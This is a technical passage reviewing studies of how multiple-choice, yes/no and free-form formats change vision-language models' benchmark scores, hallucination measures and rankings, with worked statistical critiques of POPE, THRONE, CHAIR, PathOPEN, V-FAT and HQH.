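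Strict grading can't explain the gap for counting, since the answers are numbers. A model that counts 19 cupcakes is wrong in free form, but it can still pick 20 from a list of 14, 17, 20, 22 and 26. The gap also varies widely between models. Adding options raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 25% to 77% but left Qwen3.5-9B's at 28.5%. When Qwen3-VL-4B reasoned step by step, it scored 18% without options and 37% with them, so its gap shrank by almost two thirds.

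For the altered attributes, the judge model accepts paraphrases, but it may reject a true answer that describes a different feature than the reference does. That could explain some of the remaining 32 points, though probably not most of them. Some of these questions include a reminder of what the object normally looks like, which lowered the free-form score from 32% to 28% but raised the multiple-choice score from 81% to 87%. In the multiple-choice format, a reminder that ropes are normally thin and round is practically a hint to choose a different option.

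### Crop photos with and without a list

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. They showed eight open models 9,161 photos of crops, weeds, pests and plant diseases, and asked about each photo in both multiple-choice and open form. The multiple-choice version lists up to four classes, such as diseases, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know". The open version asks for a one-sentence answer, which a judge model grades.

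Every model scored 12.0 to 27.7 points lower without the list of answer options than with a list that used the easier of two sets of distractors, drawn from other datasets. Ranario and colleagues conclude that much of the multiple-choice accuracy comes from the list.

The comparison is only partly matched, though. In 30% of the multiple-choice items the right class isn't listed, and the right answer is "None of the above". A model can get those items right without knowing what is wrong with the plant. Ranario and colleagues also publish accuracy for the items where the right class was listed, which makes a fairer comparison:

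| Model | Open question | With options, all items | With options, right class listed | Open, plus random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.0% | 54.7% | 53.4% | 39% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 35.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% | 46% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14.4% | 41.2% | 29.8% | 29% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7 | 25.3% | 37.3% | 35.5% | 38% |

The last column uses the 16.9% that random answers scored on this test. For three of the four models, guessing would account for the whole gap on items where the right class was listed. Only Qwen3.6 gained clearly more, about 14 points. ReVeL's rewritten questions gave a similar result, and guessing accounted for most of the drop on image benchmarks. But Muse-Glimmer and Ministral often chose "None of the above" when the right class was listed, which lowers their figures in the fourth column. They might have gained more from a list without that option.

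The open scores depend heavily on the grader. The judge accepts an answer only if it identifies the right class specifically enough to rule out every other class in the dataset. For example, it accepts "okra" for a class labelled "Ladies finger", but rejects "early blight" when the right answer is "target spot", another disease of the same crop. When Ranario and colleagues graded the same answers with lenient text matching, the scores rose by 4.7 to 17.4 points. MiniCPM's rose from 26.2% to 43.6%, so its score with options was higher than its open score under the judge but lower than its open score under text matching.

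Text matching gives the more lenient score, but not a better one, because it can accept the wrong disease if its name shares a word such as "blight" or "spot" with the right one. The judge's standard, however, is sometimes impossible to meet, because six of the datasets name their classes only by number and no ordinary description of a photo will match "class 4".

The effect also varied with the subject:

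- **Species:** average accuracy was 50.0% with distractors from other datasets, 40.0% with distractors from the same dataset and 14.6% without options. Many of these datasets contain closely related plants or use abbreviated names.
- **Quality and ripeness:** average accuracy was 37.1% with distractors from other datasets and 39.5% without options. The classes are everyday words such as "ripe", which a description of the photo is likely to include anyway.

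Species photos aren't especially hard to tell apart. A small conventional image classifier, trained on ten labelled photos per class, scored highest on species, at 79.5%. This suggests a lot of the drop comes from having to produce the name, which is a different problem from failing to see the plant. Failing to name the plant is still a real failure for a farmer who wants the name.

### Video, sound and text together

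Al Nazi and colleagues extended the comparison to sound and video by testing two Qwen3-Omni models with and without answer options. Two judge models graded the open answers. Without the options, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 66% when the video, sound and text were all about the same thing, and from about 66% to about 6% when two of the three inputs had been replaced with material about something else.

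The first drop is the more reliable measure of how much answer options raise scores. With five options, a model that knew 66% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 73%, so guessing explains around 7 of the 24 points. The questions ask for facts, such as which film features a typewriter, and each wrong option is the right answer to the same question about something else. A model that can't recall the film's title may recognise it among the options.

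The 60-point drop is harder to interpret because removing the options also makes the question ambiguous. Suppose the text is about a dog, the video shows a bell and the sound is of a train. Annotators set the right answer by checking which of the three had a matching option. If only the dog had one, that option was right. Annotators decided that a model should decline to answer in at most 4% of these items, so the options nearly always identified the one input that hadn't been replaced. Without the options, a model could give a true answer about the bell and get no credit.

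When the video and sound were changed but the text was not, the two models scored around 80% with answer options and under 5% without them. Without options, the models may often have answered about the wrong input or declined to answer. Al Nazi and colleagues instead take the gap to mean that models can't use the text alone unless they have options. That seems less likely, because people could identify the subject from the text 94% of the time, and the models rely on text more than on video or sound.

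The two judges agreed on 96.6% of the answers. That rules out careless grading, but both judges had the same reference answer, so they would both reject a true answer about the bell.

Some findings didn't depend on the format. Replacing the text lowered scores by about 20 points with or without answer options. Replacing the sound lowered them by less than 3 points, so these models make little use of sound in either format.

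### Misleading questions

Options can also protect a model from a misleading question, because the correct answer is listed. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 4,026 questions, half with options and half without. They made both versions from the same image and question, at three levels. Level 1 has a neutral question about an unusual image, Level 2 has an ordinary image and a false claim in the question, and Level 3 has an unusual image and a false claim that matches what people would expect.

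| Model | Level 1: options / none | Level 2: options / none | Level 3: options / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% / 80.5% | 78.8% / 71.2% | 95.4% / 77.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5% / 68.5% | 83.1% / 78.5% | 77.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5% / 73.5% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 82.5% / 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% / 67.9% | 74.2% / 40.4% | 73.8% / 58.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2% / 62.3% | 59.6% / 64.6% | 55.0% / 49.0% |
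| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0% / 56.6% | 46.4% / 60.9% | 40.4% / 47.7% |

Averaged over the levels, eleven of the twelve models scored 2 to 21 points higher on the multiple-choice version than on the open one. The gap was largest for the Qwen2.5-VL models at level 2, where the two versions differ in more than the list of options. The multiple-choice version asks the model to choose between what the image shows and what the question falsely claims. The open version asks it to explain the scene as if that claim were true, which encourages it to accept the claim.

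Guessing could also matter a lot. If the truth and the false claim were the only two options, a model that knew 40.4% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70.2%, close to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 74.2%.

The format also limits which errors a model can make. V-FAT separates trap answers, which repeat the false claim (or the usual expectation), from other wrong answers. Its Visual Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance, where resistance is the share of all answers that avoid the trap. If a model is right 60% of the time and can choose only between the truth and the trap, every error is a trap answer, so resistance and the score are both 60%. In free form, the same model might be equally accurate, but half of its errors might be something else, such as a third colour that nobody mentioned. Resistance is then 80% and the score is 69%, even though the model is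 no better at resisting the claim.

Gemma 3 scored higher without answer options at all three levels, by nearly 15 points at level 2. Random guessing can't explain the gap, because guessing raises multiple-choice scores. Seeing the falsehood among the options may have led the model to choose it, or the model may have handled the answer format badly.

### Right in free form, wrong with options

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that models answer correctly in open form but get wrong in another format. They gave models open questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photos, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each one as a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question. For example, "What is the person near the garbage bin wearing?" became the yes/no question "Is the person near the garbage bin wearing a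 coat?" If the model got either version wrong, they counted its answers as inconsistent.

Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were each inconsistent on more than 15% of the questions. On another benchmark, SEED-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent on up to 38% of the questions in a category. Counting and spatial relations were among the worst categories.

A model that can produce "a coat" unaided should be able to confirm it, and the inconsistency rate overstates how often models fail to do so. A question counts as inconsistent if the model fails either version, so a failure rate of 8% on each version would be enough for a total of about 15% if the failures were independent.

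People who checked samples of 100 rewritten questions also found wrong answers in 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions. Together, these errors could affect up to about 8.5% of questions. A model that answered a faulty question truthfully would count as inconsistent, so the errors alone might explain as much as half of a 15% inconsistency rate.

Models also change their answers when the format stays the same. In the agricultural study, only 44% to 84% of multiple-choice items got the same answer in all three runs of an identical prompt. Those models chose their words partly at random, so the figures don't carry over directly. Asking each GQA question twice in free form would show how much of the inconsistency is unrelated to format.

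A more basic limit is that a test which starts from right answers can only find losses. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Right as yes/no | Wrong as yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Right in free form (600) | 510 | 90 |
| Wrong in free form (400) | 200 | 200 |

The first row gives an inconsistency rate of 15%, yet accuracy rises from 60% to 71% because the model guesses half of the other 400 correctly. Fan and colleagues' design covers only the first row, so their result is compatible with the studies in which options raised scores. It also shows that a higher score with options can hide a fair number of new errors. OVO-S-Bench's pilot is more informative on this point because its figures cover changes in both directions.

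### Where the model looks

Fan and colleagues think models get these questions wrong because they make less use of the image. To test this, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing. Because information from the image can reach the answer through any of a model's many layers, they combined the weights from all the layers to estimate how much each patch of the image contributed to the answer.

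For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GQA, the share of attention on the object asked about was 19% for open questions, 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V\*Bench, the share fell by about half. Attention was similar across formats in the early layers and diverged in the middle ones, roughly layers 12 to 22. The wording of the question had about three times as much effect as added instructions such as "Answer with Yes or No".

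Confirming that an object is a coat may take less attention to the image than naming it, so lower attention isn't necessarily a fault. Fan and colleagues therefore changed the attention while the model was answering, in two ways. One raised the total attention on the image to the level for the open question. The other kept the total fixed and moved more of it onto the right object.

| Change in accuracy (points) | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple choice | GQA, both formats |
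|---|---|---|---|
| More attention on the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 |
| More attention on the right object | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that misplaced attention is the principal cause of the errors. The gains are evidence that attention plays a part, but they are too small to show that it is the principal cause. The version of V\* used here has only about 300 questions, so 2.7 points is about eight questions. Moving attention onto the right object also requires knowing where the object is, which might help with open questions too. Running the same intervention on open questions would show whether the gain is specific to the restricted formats.

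A training experiment gives somewhat better support. Fan and colleagues added eight trainable tokens to the yes/no and multiple-choice prompts and left the model unchanged. They trained the tokens to give right answers and to reproduce the attention pattern of the open question. On V\*, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 67.0% to 69.5%. Training only for right answers lowered it to 65.7%, so the attention target mattered. The effect on POPE was small. Four of the five models gained between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and GLM-4.1V lost 1.3.

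### Describing an object, then denying it

The self-calibration study by Chen and colleagues found the reverse pattern. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said that some of the objects it had made up in its descriptions were not in the image. Chen and colleagues attributed this to language habits in long outputs.

Chen and colleagues' test has the same limit as *Tinted Frames*, in reverse. They asked only about objects that weren't there, so every "no" counted as an improvement. The model would surely have answered "no" about some real objects too, had they been included. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 does this for about 9% of the objects that are present.

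Suppose the model did the same with its own descriptions. Out of 1,000 objects mentioned, 143 would be false, and going by the published figures, the model would reject about 55 of them. It would also reject about 77 of the 857 real ones. Deleting everything it rejected would remove more real objects than false ones, although the share of false objects would still fall from 14.3% to about 10%. The number of real objects lost would probably be lower than this, because a model is more likely to confirm an object that it has just mentioned. The experiment shows that yes/no answers catch some of the errors in descriptions, but not that they are more accurate overall.

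Scores on the two formats can also worsen together. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on detailed descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. They expected this to teach LLaVA-1.5 to guess at details it couldn't make out. After training, a larger share of the objects in its AMBER descriptions were false, and its F1 on POPE's yes/no questions fell, with larger drops as the training data grew.

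## Whether the formats rank models alike and agree with human judgement

People mostly use benchmarks to choose between models or to decide whether a new method has helped. For choosing a model, a change in the ranking matters more than an equal drop in every score. If removing the answer options lowers every model's score by 20 points, the best model is still the best. But if it moves the third-ranked model into first place, anyone who relied on the multiple-choice scores picked the wrong model for free-form use.

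### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Li and colleagues have a convenient example with five models. They asked each model for captions in two ways, once for "a short caption" and once for "a brief description", and computed the share of false objects (CHAIRi):

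| Model | Short caption | Rank | Brief description | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 2 | 9.2% | 2 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 3 | 18.8% | 4 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 4 | 18.2% | 3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 5 | 30.2% | 5 |

Only LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swap places in the ranking, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Li and colleagues concluded that CHAIR is unstable because switching between two similar requests can double a model's score. That is a fair criticism of CHAIR as a measure of how often a model hallucinates, but the ranking barely changed.

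The order of these five models on the random version of POPE has a correlation of 0.9 with their order on the first set of captions and 0.7 with their order on the second. The order of the bottom three on POPE means little, though, because they answered "yes" to nearly every question.

Li and colleagues also checked whether individual answers matched the captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445. InstructBLIP's result is weak evidence of agreement because its captions averaged about eight words, which left little room for a contradiction.

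### Low agreement: POPE and THRONE

Kaul and colleagues compared POPE's yes/no questions with THRONE's full descriptions on a larger set of eleven models. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.2. It rose to 0.4 with POPE-C, which asks about all 80 object types in every photo, as THRONE does.

Response bias is one likely reason for the difference. On POPE, LLaVA-1.3 answered "yes" to about 71% of questions about absent objects, an estimate from its precision and recall, and its F1 was a low 73.0. Yet its descriptions were the second best of the eleven. A tendency to answer "yes" does little harm in descriptions, because the model isn't asked about particular objects.

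Kaul and colleagues also report that in three pairs of models, the newer one generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. The model names suggest that these are the pairs:

| Older and newer model | THRONE, COCO photos | THRONE, Objects365 photos |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

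Two of the three drops are under a point. MiniGPT's drop becomes a small gain if each object is decided by a simple majority of THRONE's nine votes instead of a unanimous vote. LLaVA's drop is large, but the newer LLaVA did better on the Objects365 photos. These results give little support to the idea that newer models generally get worse at descriptions.

A model's rank can also change a lot when the format stays the same. On THRONE, LLaVA-1.5 came ninth of eleven models with COCO photos and second with Objects365 photos. Across all eleven models, the published scores on the two photo collections have a correlation of about 0.70. Kaul and colleagues report 0.90, but they leave out one outlier, apparently LLaVA-1.5. Given the lower figure, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 between THRONE and a different test is less surprising.

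The formats can also differ on how much a method helps and which model it helps more. Kaul and colleagues trained two LLaVA models to begin by listing which objects are present and absent, and had them do the same during testing. LLaVA-1.5 gained 17 points on THRONE but less than one on POPE, while LLaVA-1.3 gained 5 points on THRONE and nearly 10 on POPE.

### Low agreement: microscope images

*PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats on microscope images of human tissue. Two pathologists selected 157 cases and wrote a five-option question, a yes/no question and one or two open questions for each. Six models with four to eight billion parameters answered the questions.

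On these questions, the rank correlation between multiple choice and open questions was 0.54. The yes/no ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with each of the other two. When Naeem and colleagues averaged over three datasets per format, the correlation between multiple choice and open questions fell to 0.20. Patho-R1, a model trained for pathology, came first on multiple choice and fifth on open questions, while LLaVA-Med went from fifth to second.

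Those two moves can't come from PathOPEN's own questions, because their squared rank differences alone add up to 16 + 9 = 25, which caps the rank correlation among six models at 0.29. They presumably come from the averaged comparison, where the multiple-choice and open questions were drawn largely from different datasets. A model could change rank there because it was better at one dataset's images, regardless of format.

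Grading is another problem. Naeem and colleagues scored open answers with token F1, which measures word overlap with reference answers that averaged 23 words. An answer with the wrong diagnosis but otherwise similar wording would still score well. A second measure they checked, based on similarity of meaning, ranked the models almost identically (0.94), but it relies on the same references and doesn't test whether an answer is true.

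The limits on answer length may have affected the ranking too. Models that normally give a bare answer could produce only 16 tokens, while LLaVA-Med and Quilt-LLaVA could produce 96 and Patho-R1 could produce 256. If these limits also applied to the open questions, a 16-token answer would hold perhaps 12 words. Even if all 12 were in a 23-word reference, token F1 would be 24/35, or 0.69. The models with higher limits did not have this ceiling, but Patho-R1 still came fifth, so a higher limit alone wasn't enough for a high rank.

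### High agreement

LongHalQA's results are much more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues had nine models write free-form continuations of 400 partial descriptions and conversations, which GPT-4 then graded. They describe the resulting ranking as largely consistent with the multiple-choice one. The ranks they published have a correlation of 0.93, and no model's position differs by more than two places.

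Part of that agreement comes from including very good and very bad models. The two largest models came first and second in both formats, and Fuyu-8B came last in both. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.77. Five of those six scored within five points of each other in free form, where the margin of error on 400 items is also about five points, so some of the remaining differences in rank between the formats may be due to chance.

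Fang and colleagues also report agreement. They turned TruthfulVQA's multiple-choice questions into open ones, had nine models answer them, and let their trained judge, TruthfulJudge, pick the better answer in each pairing. From the wins they computed Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a model's expected share of wins depends on its lead in points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

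Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 1618.5, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 1613.3 and GPT-4o with 1581.2. Fang and colleagues say this ranking is consistent with the multiple-choice ranking, but they do not report a correlation.

There are reasons to doubt the Elo ranking itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished at least 71 points behind LLaVA-Mistral-7B, a far smaller and older model, which implies that the judge would pick the LLaVA model's answers at least 60% of the time. Qwen's 32-point lead over GPT-4o implies that Qwen should win about 55% of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4o won 51.4% in Fang and colleagues' human evaluation. TruthfulJudge was built from a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, so it may be biased towards answers in that family's style.

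V-FAT, the 2026 benchmark of misleading questions, tests more recent models. For the six models whose scores appear in the previous section, the correlation between scores with and without options is 0.94 at level 1, 0.14 at level 2 and 0.94 at level 3. Level 2 is the only level at which the two versions differ in more than the list of options, because only its open version asks the model to explain a false claim as if it were true. The contrast suggests that the task matters more than the presence of options, though six models are too few to prove this.

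### How little a few models can establish

Correlations from so few models are very imprecise. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% threshold. With eleven it has to reach about 0.62. The last column below gives a rough 95% range for each result, using a standard approximation that is least reliable for the smallest samples:

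| Comparison | Models | ρ | Same content? | Grading of free text | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE and THRONE | 11 | 0.2 | Partly | Small language models and object labels | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| POPE-C and THRONE | 11 | 0.4 | Same photos and object types | Same | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| PathOPEN, averaged over datasets | 6 | 0.20 | Mostly different | Token F1 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| PathOPEN alone | 6 | 0.54 | Same cases, different questions | Token F1 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
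| LongHalQA | 9 | 0.93 | Same images and openings | GPT-4 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

The PathOPEN results are compatible with anything from rankings that tend to reverse to rankings that nearly match, as Naeem and colleagues acknowledge. POPE and THRONE probably don't rank models almost identically, but their rankings could still be moderately strongly related. The true ranges of uncertainty are probably wider, because related models, such as two versions of LLaMA-Adapter, count as separate data points although they tend to behave alike.

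Agreement between formats was higher when their content was more alike, both in THRONE (0.4 against 0.2) and in PathOPEN (0.54 against 0.20). It was highest in LongHalQA, where both formats continue the same text and a strong language model graded the free-form version. But LongHalQA differs from PathOPEN in both content and grading, so these studies can't separate the two effects. To separate them, a study could grade the same open answers by word overlap, by a judge model and by people, then rank the models under each method.

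### Four checks on a benchmark

Before comparing two benchmarks, it helps to know whether each one agrees with itself. Yan and colleagues borrowed four checks from psychological testing and applied them to existing hallucination benchmarks and their own, HQH. They used 20 versions of nine open models from 2023:

- **Repeat the test** with a different random seed and correlate the models' scores.
- **Reword the test** and correlate the scores with the originals.
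- **Check the labels** by having people review a sample of the questions and reference answers.
- **Compare with people**, who read a sample of the responses and mark whether they contain anything inconsistent with the image.

All the correlations are Pearson correlations, which use the scores instead of the ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, even if one set is much lower.

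| Benchmark | Format | Repeated | Reworded | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free-form answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Free-form answer | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

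In the label check, 84% of the sampled POPE items and 90% of AMBER's yes/no items were valid. The POPE figure is close to the 85% that Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling implies.

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE use a language model to grade each answer on a scale. Their scores changed about as much when Yan and colleagues repeated the test as when they reworded it, so the wording seems to matter little. Yan and colleagues attribute the randomness to the grading model. Even with a correlation of 0.91, the top-ranked models can differ considerably. Two runs of GAVIE with the same questions had only two models in common among their top five.

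A correlation also depends on how different the tested models are. If random error is independent between two runs, the expected correlation is

spread² / (spread² + error²)

where spread is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and error is the standard deviation of the noise. With a spread of 14 points and an error of 2, that is 196/200, or 0.98. If the models are closer together, with a spread of 3 points, the same test has a correlation of only 9/13, or 0.69. Yan and colleagues' models range from very weak to fairly good, so their figures are probably too optimistic for comparing a handful of leading models.

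### What agreement with people means here

POPE's correlation of 0.96 with human judgement shows only that searching for "yes" or "no" is a good way to mark responses to POPE's own questions, since those are the responses the annotators judged. It doesn't show that people would rank the models as POPE does. The marking method isn't perfect because some models answer correctly and then add an explanation containing a false statement. A model could also answer POPE's questions very well and still write bad descriptions, so the correlation of 0.96 with people doesn't conflict with the correlation of 0.2 with THRONE.

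OpenCHAIR's 0.68 reflects a harder task. OpenCHAIR counts only false objects, but the annotators also objected to wrong colours, numbers and positions. It also computes the share of objects that are false, while the annotators marked whether a response contained any error. Some of the disagreement would remain even if OpenCHAIR judged every object perfectly.

HQH does best overall. POPE scores slightly higher on repetition and agreement with people, but HQH has a clear advantage over it in the reworded column. Yan and colleagues designed HQH after finding faults in the other benchmarks and then judged it by their own criteria, so an independent group should repeat the comparison. Still, HQH counts errors instead of grading on a scale, which is a plausible reason for its improvement over MMHal-Bench and GAVIE.

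### Negated questions

The test in the reworded column depends on the format. Yan and colleagues replaced free-form questions and requests for descriptions with synonymous ones, but they replaced yes/no questions with negated versions that have the opposite right answer. For the dog photo, "Is there a bench?" might become "Is there no bench?", which changes the right answer from "no" to "yes".

Scores fell sharply for some models. Qwen-VL-7B went from 79.1% to 50.0% on POPE. Yan and colleagues attribute such drops to response bias.

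Response bias alone can't explain this one. Half of POPE's right answers are "yes" before the change and half are "yes" after it. A model that understood the negation and kept the same lean towards "no" would make the same number of mistakes as before. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% on both versions. These are the possibilities for Qwen-VL-7B:

| | Accuracy | Yes-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 79.1% | 32.5% |
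| Negated, if it understood them and kept the same lean towards "no" | 79.1% | 32.5% |
| Negated, if it reversed each of its plain answers | 79.1% | 67.5% |
| Negated, if it ignored the negation | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Negated, actual result | 50.0% | 2.1% |

The model answered "no" to 98% of the negated questions, whether or not the object was present. Its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.1 on the plain questions to zero on the negated ones. Its answers to the plain questions showed that it could tell many present objects from absent ones, but it couldn't use that ability when the question contained a negation.

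Another model, MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 language model, seems to have mostly ignored the negation. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 54.8% to 46.3%, close to the 45.2% it would have scored by giving the same answers to the opposite questions. On AMBER's yes/no questions, its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.8%, but this isn't an improvement in truthfulness, because unchanged answers would have scored 53.9%.

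POPE's correlation of 0.36 therefore largely reflects how these models handled negation. It is still a useful warning, since people sometimes ask negative questions, but it is poor evidence that POPE's ordinary questions rank models unreliably. The models are also old, and newer ones may handle negation much better. With only 20 models, the correlation is imprecise, with a rough range of −0.1 to 0.7.

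### One synonym, a tenth of the words

The low correlations for descriptions have a simpler cause. Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." This had a huge effect on how much some models wrote:

| Model | Words, original request | Words, reworded | CHAIR, original | CHAIR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 105 | 10 | 0.151 | 0.037 |
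| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 81 | 11 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 56 | 23 | 0.109 | 0.044 |
| Otter | 47 | 63 | 0.102 | 0.128 |

The first model's share of false objects fell by three quarters because its answers stopped after about ten words, though its visual ability hadn't changed. It went from worst of these four models to second best, while Otter, which wrote more, went from second best to worst.

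Evaluators can avoid this by holding length or coverage constant. A CHAIR score published without the prompt and the average response length is nearly impossible to compare with other scores.

### How POPE can be both stable and unstable

Li and colleagues claimed the opposite of what the reworded column suggests, that POPE is more stable than CHAIR when the wording changes. They tested LLaVA with four versions of each:

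| POPE question | F1 | Caption request | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | A short caption | 10.5 |
| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | A brief description | 18.8 |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | A concise description | 14.6 |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | A short textual summary | 11.6 |

The standard deviation was 0.78 for POPE and 3.22 for CHAIR. This result is compatible with Yan and colleagues' low correlation, because Li and colleagues' four questions are all affirmative and have the same right answer. A model that leans towards "yes" can therefore do so in every version. Negation changes the right answer and adds a word the model must process.

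LLaVA was a poor choice for showing stability across wordings, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question and its F1 could therefore hardly vary. With one of the four wordings, its F1 was exactly 66.67, the score for always answering "yes". Its accuracy with the standard wording was 54.4%, 4.4 points above chance.

The two studies also measure different kinds of stability. Li and colleagues measured how much one model's score varied, while Yan and colleagues tested whether 20 models kept their relative positions. If a new wording lowered every model's score by ten points, the standard deviation would suggest that POPE is unstable, even though the models' scores under the old and new wordings would correlate perfectly. Giving Li and colleagues' four affirmative questions to Yan and colleagues' 20 models would test whether ordinary paraphrases change POPE's ranking.
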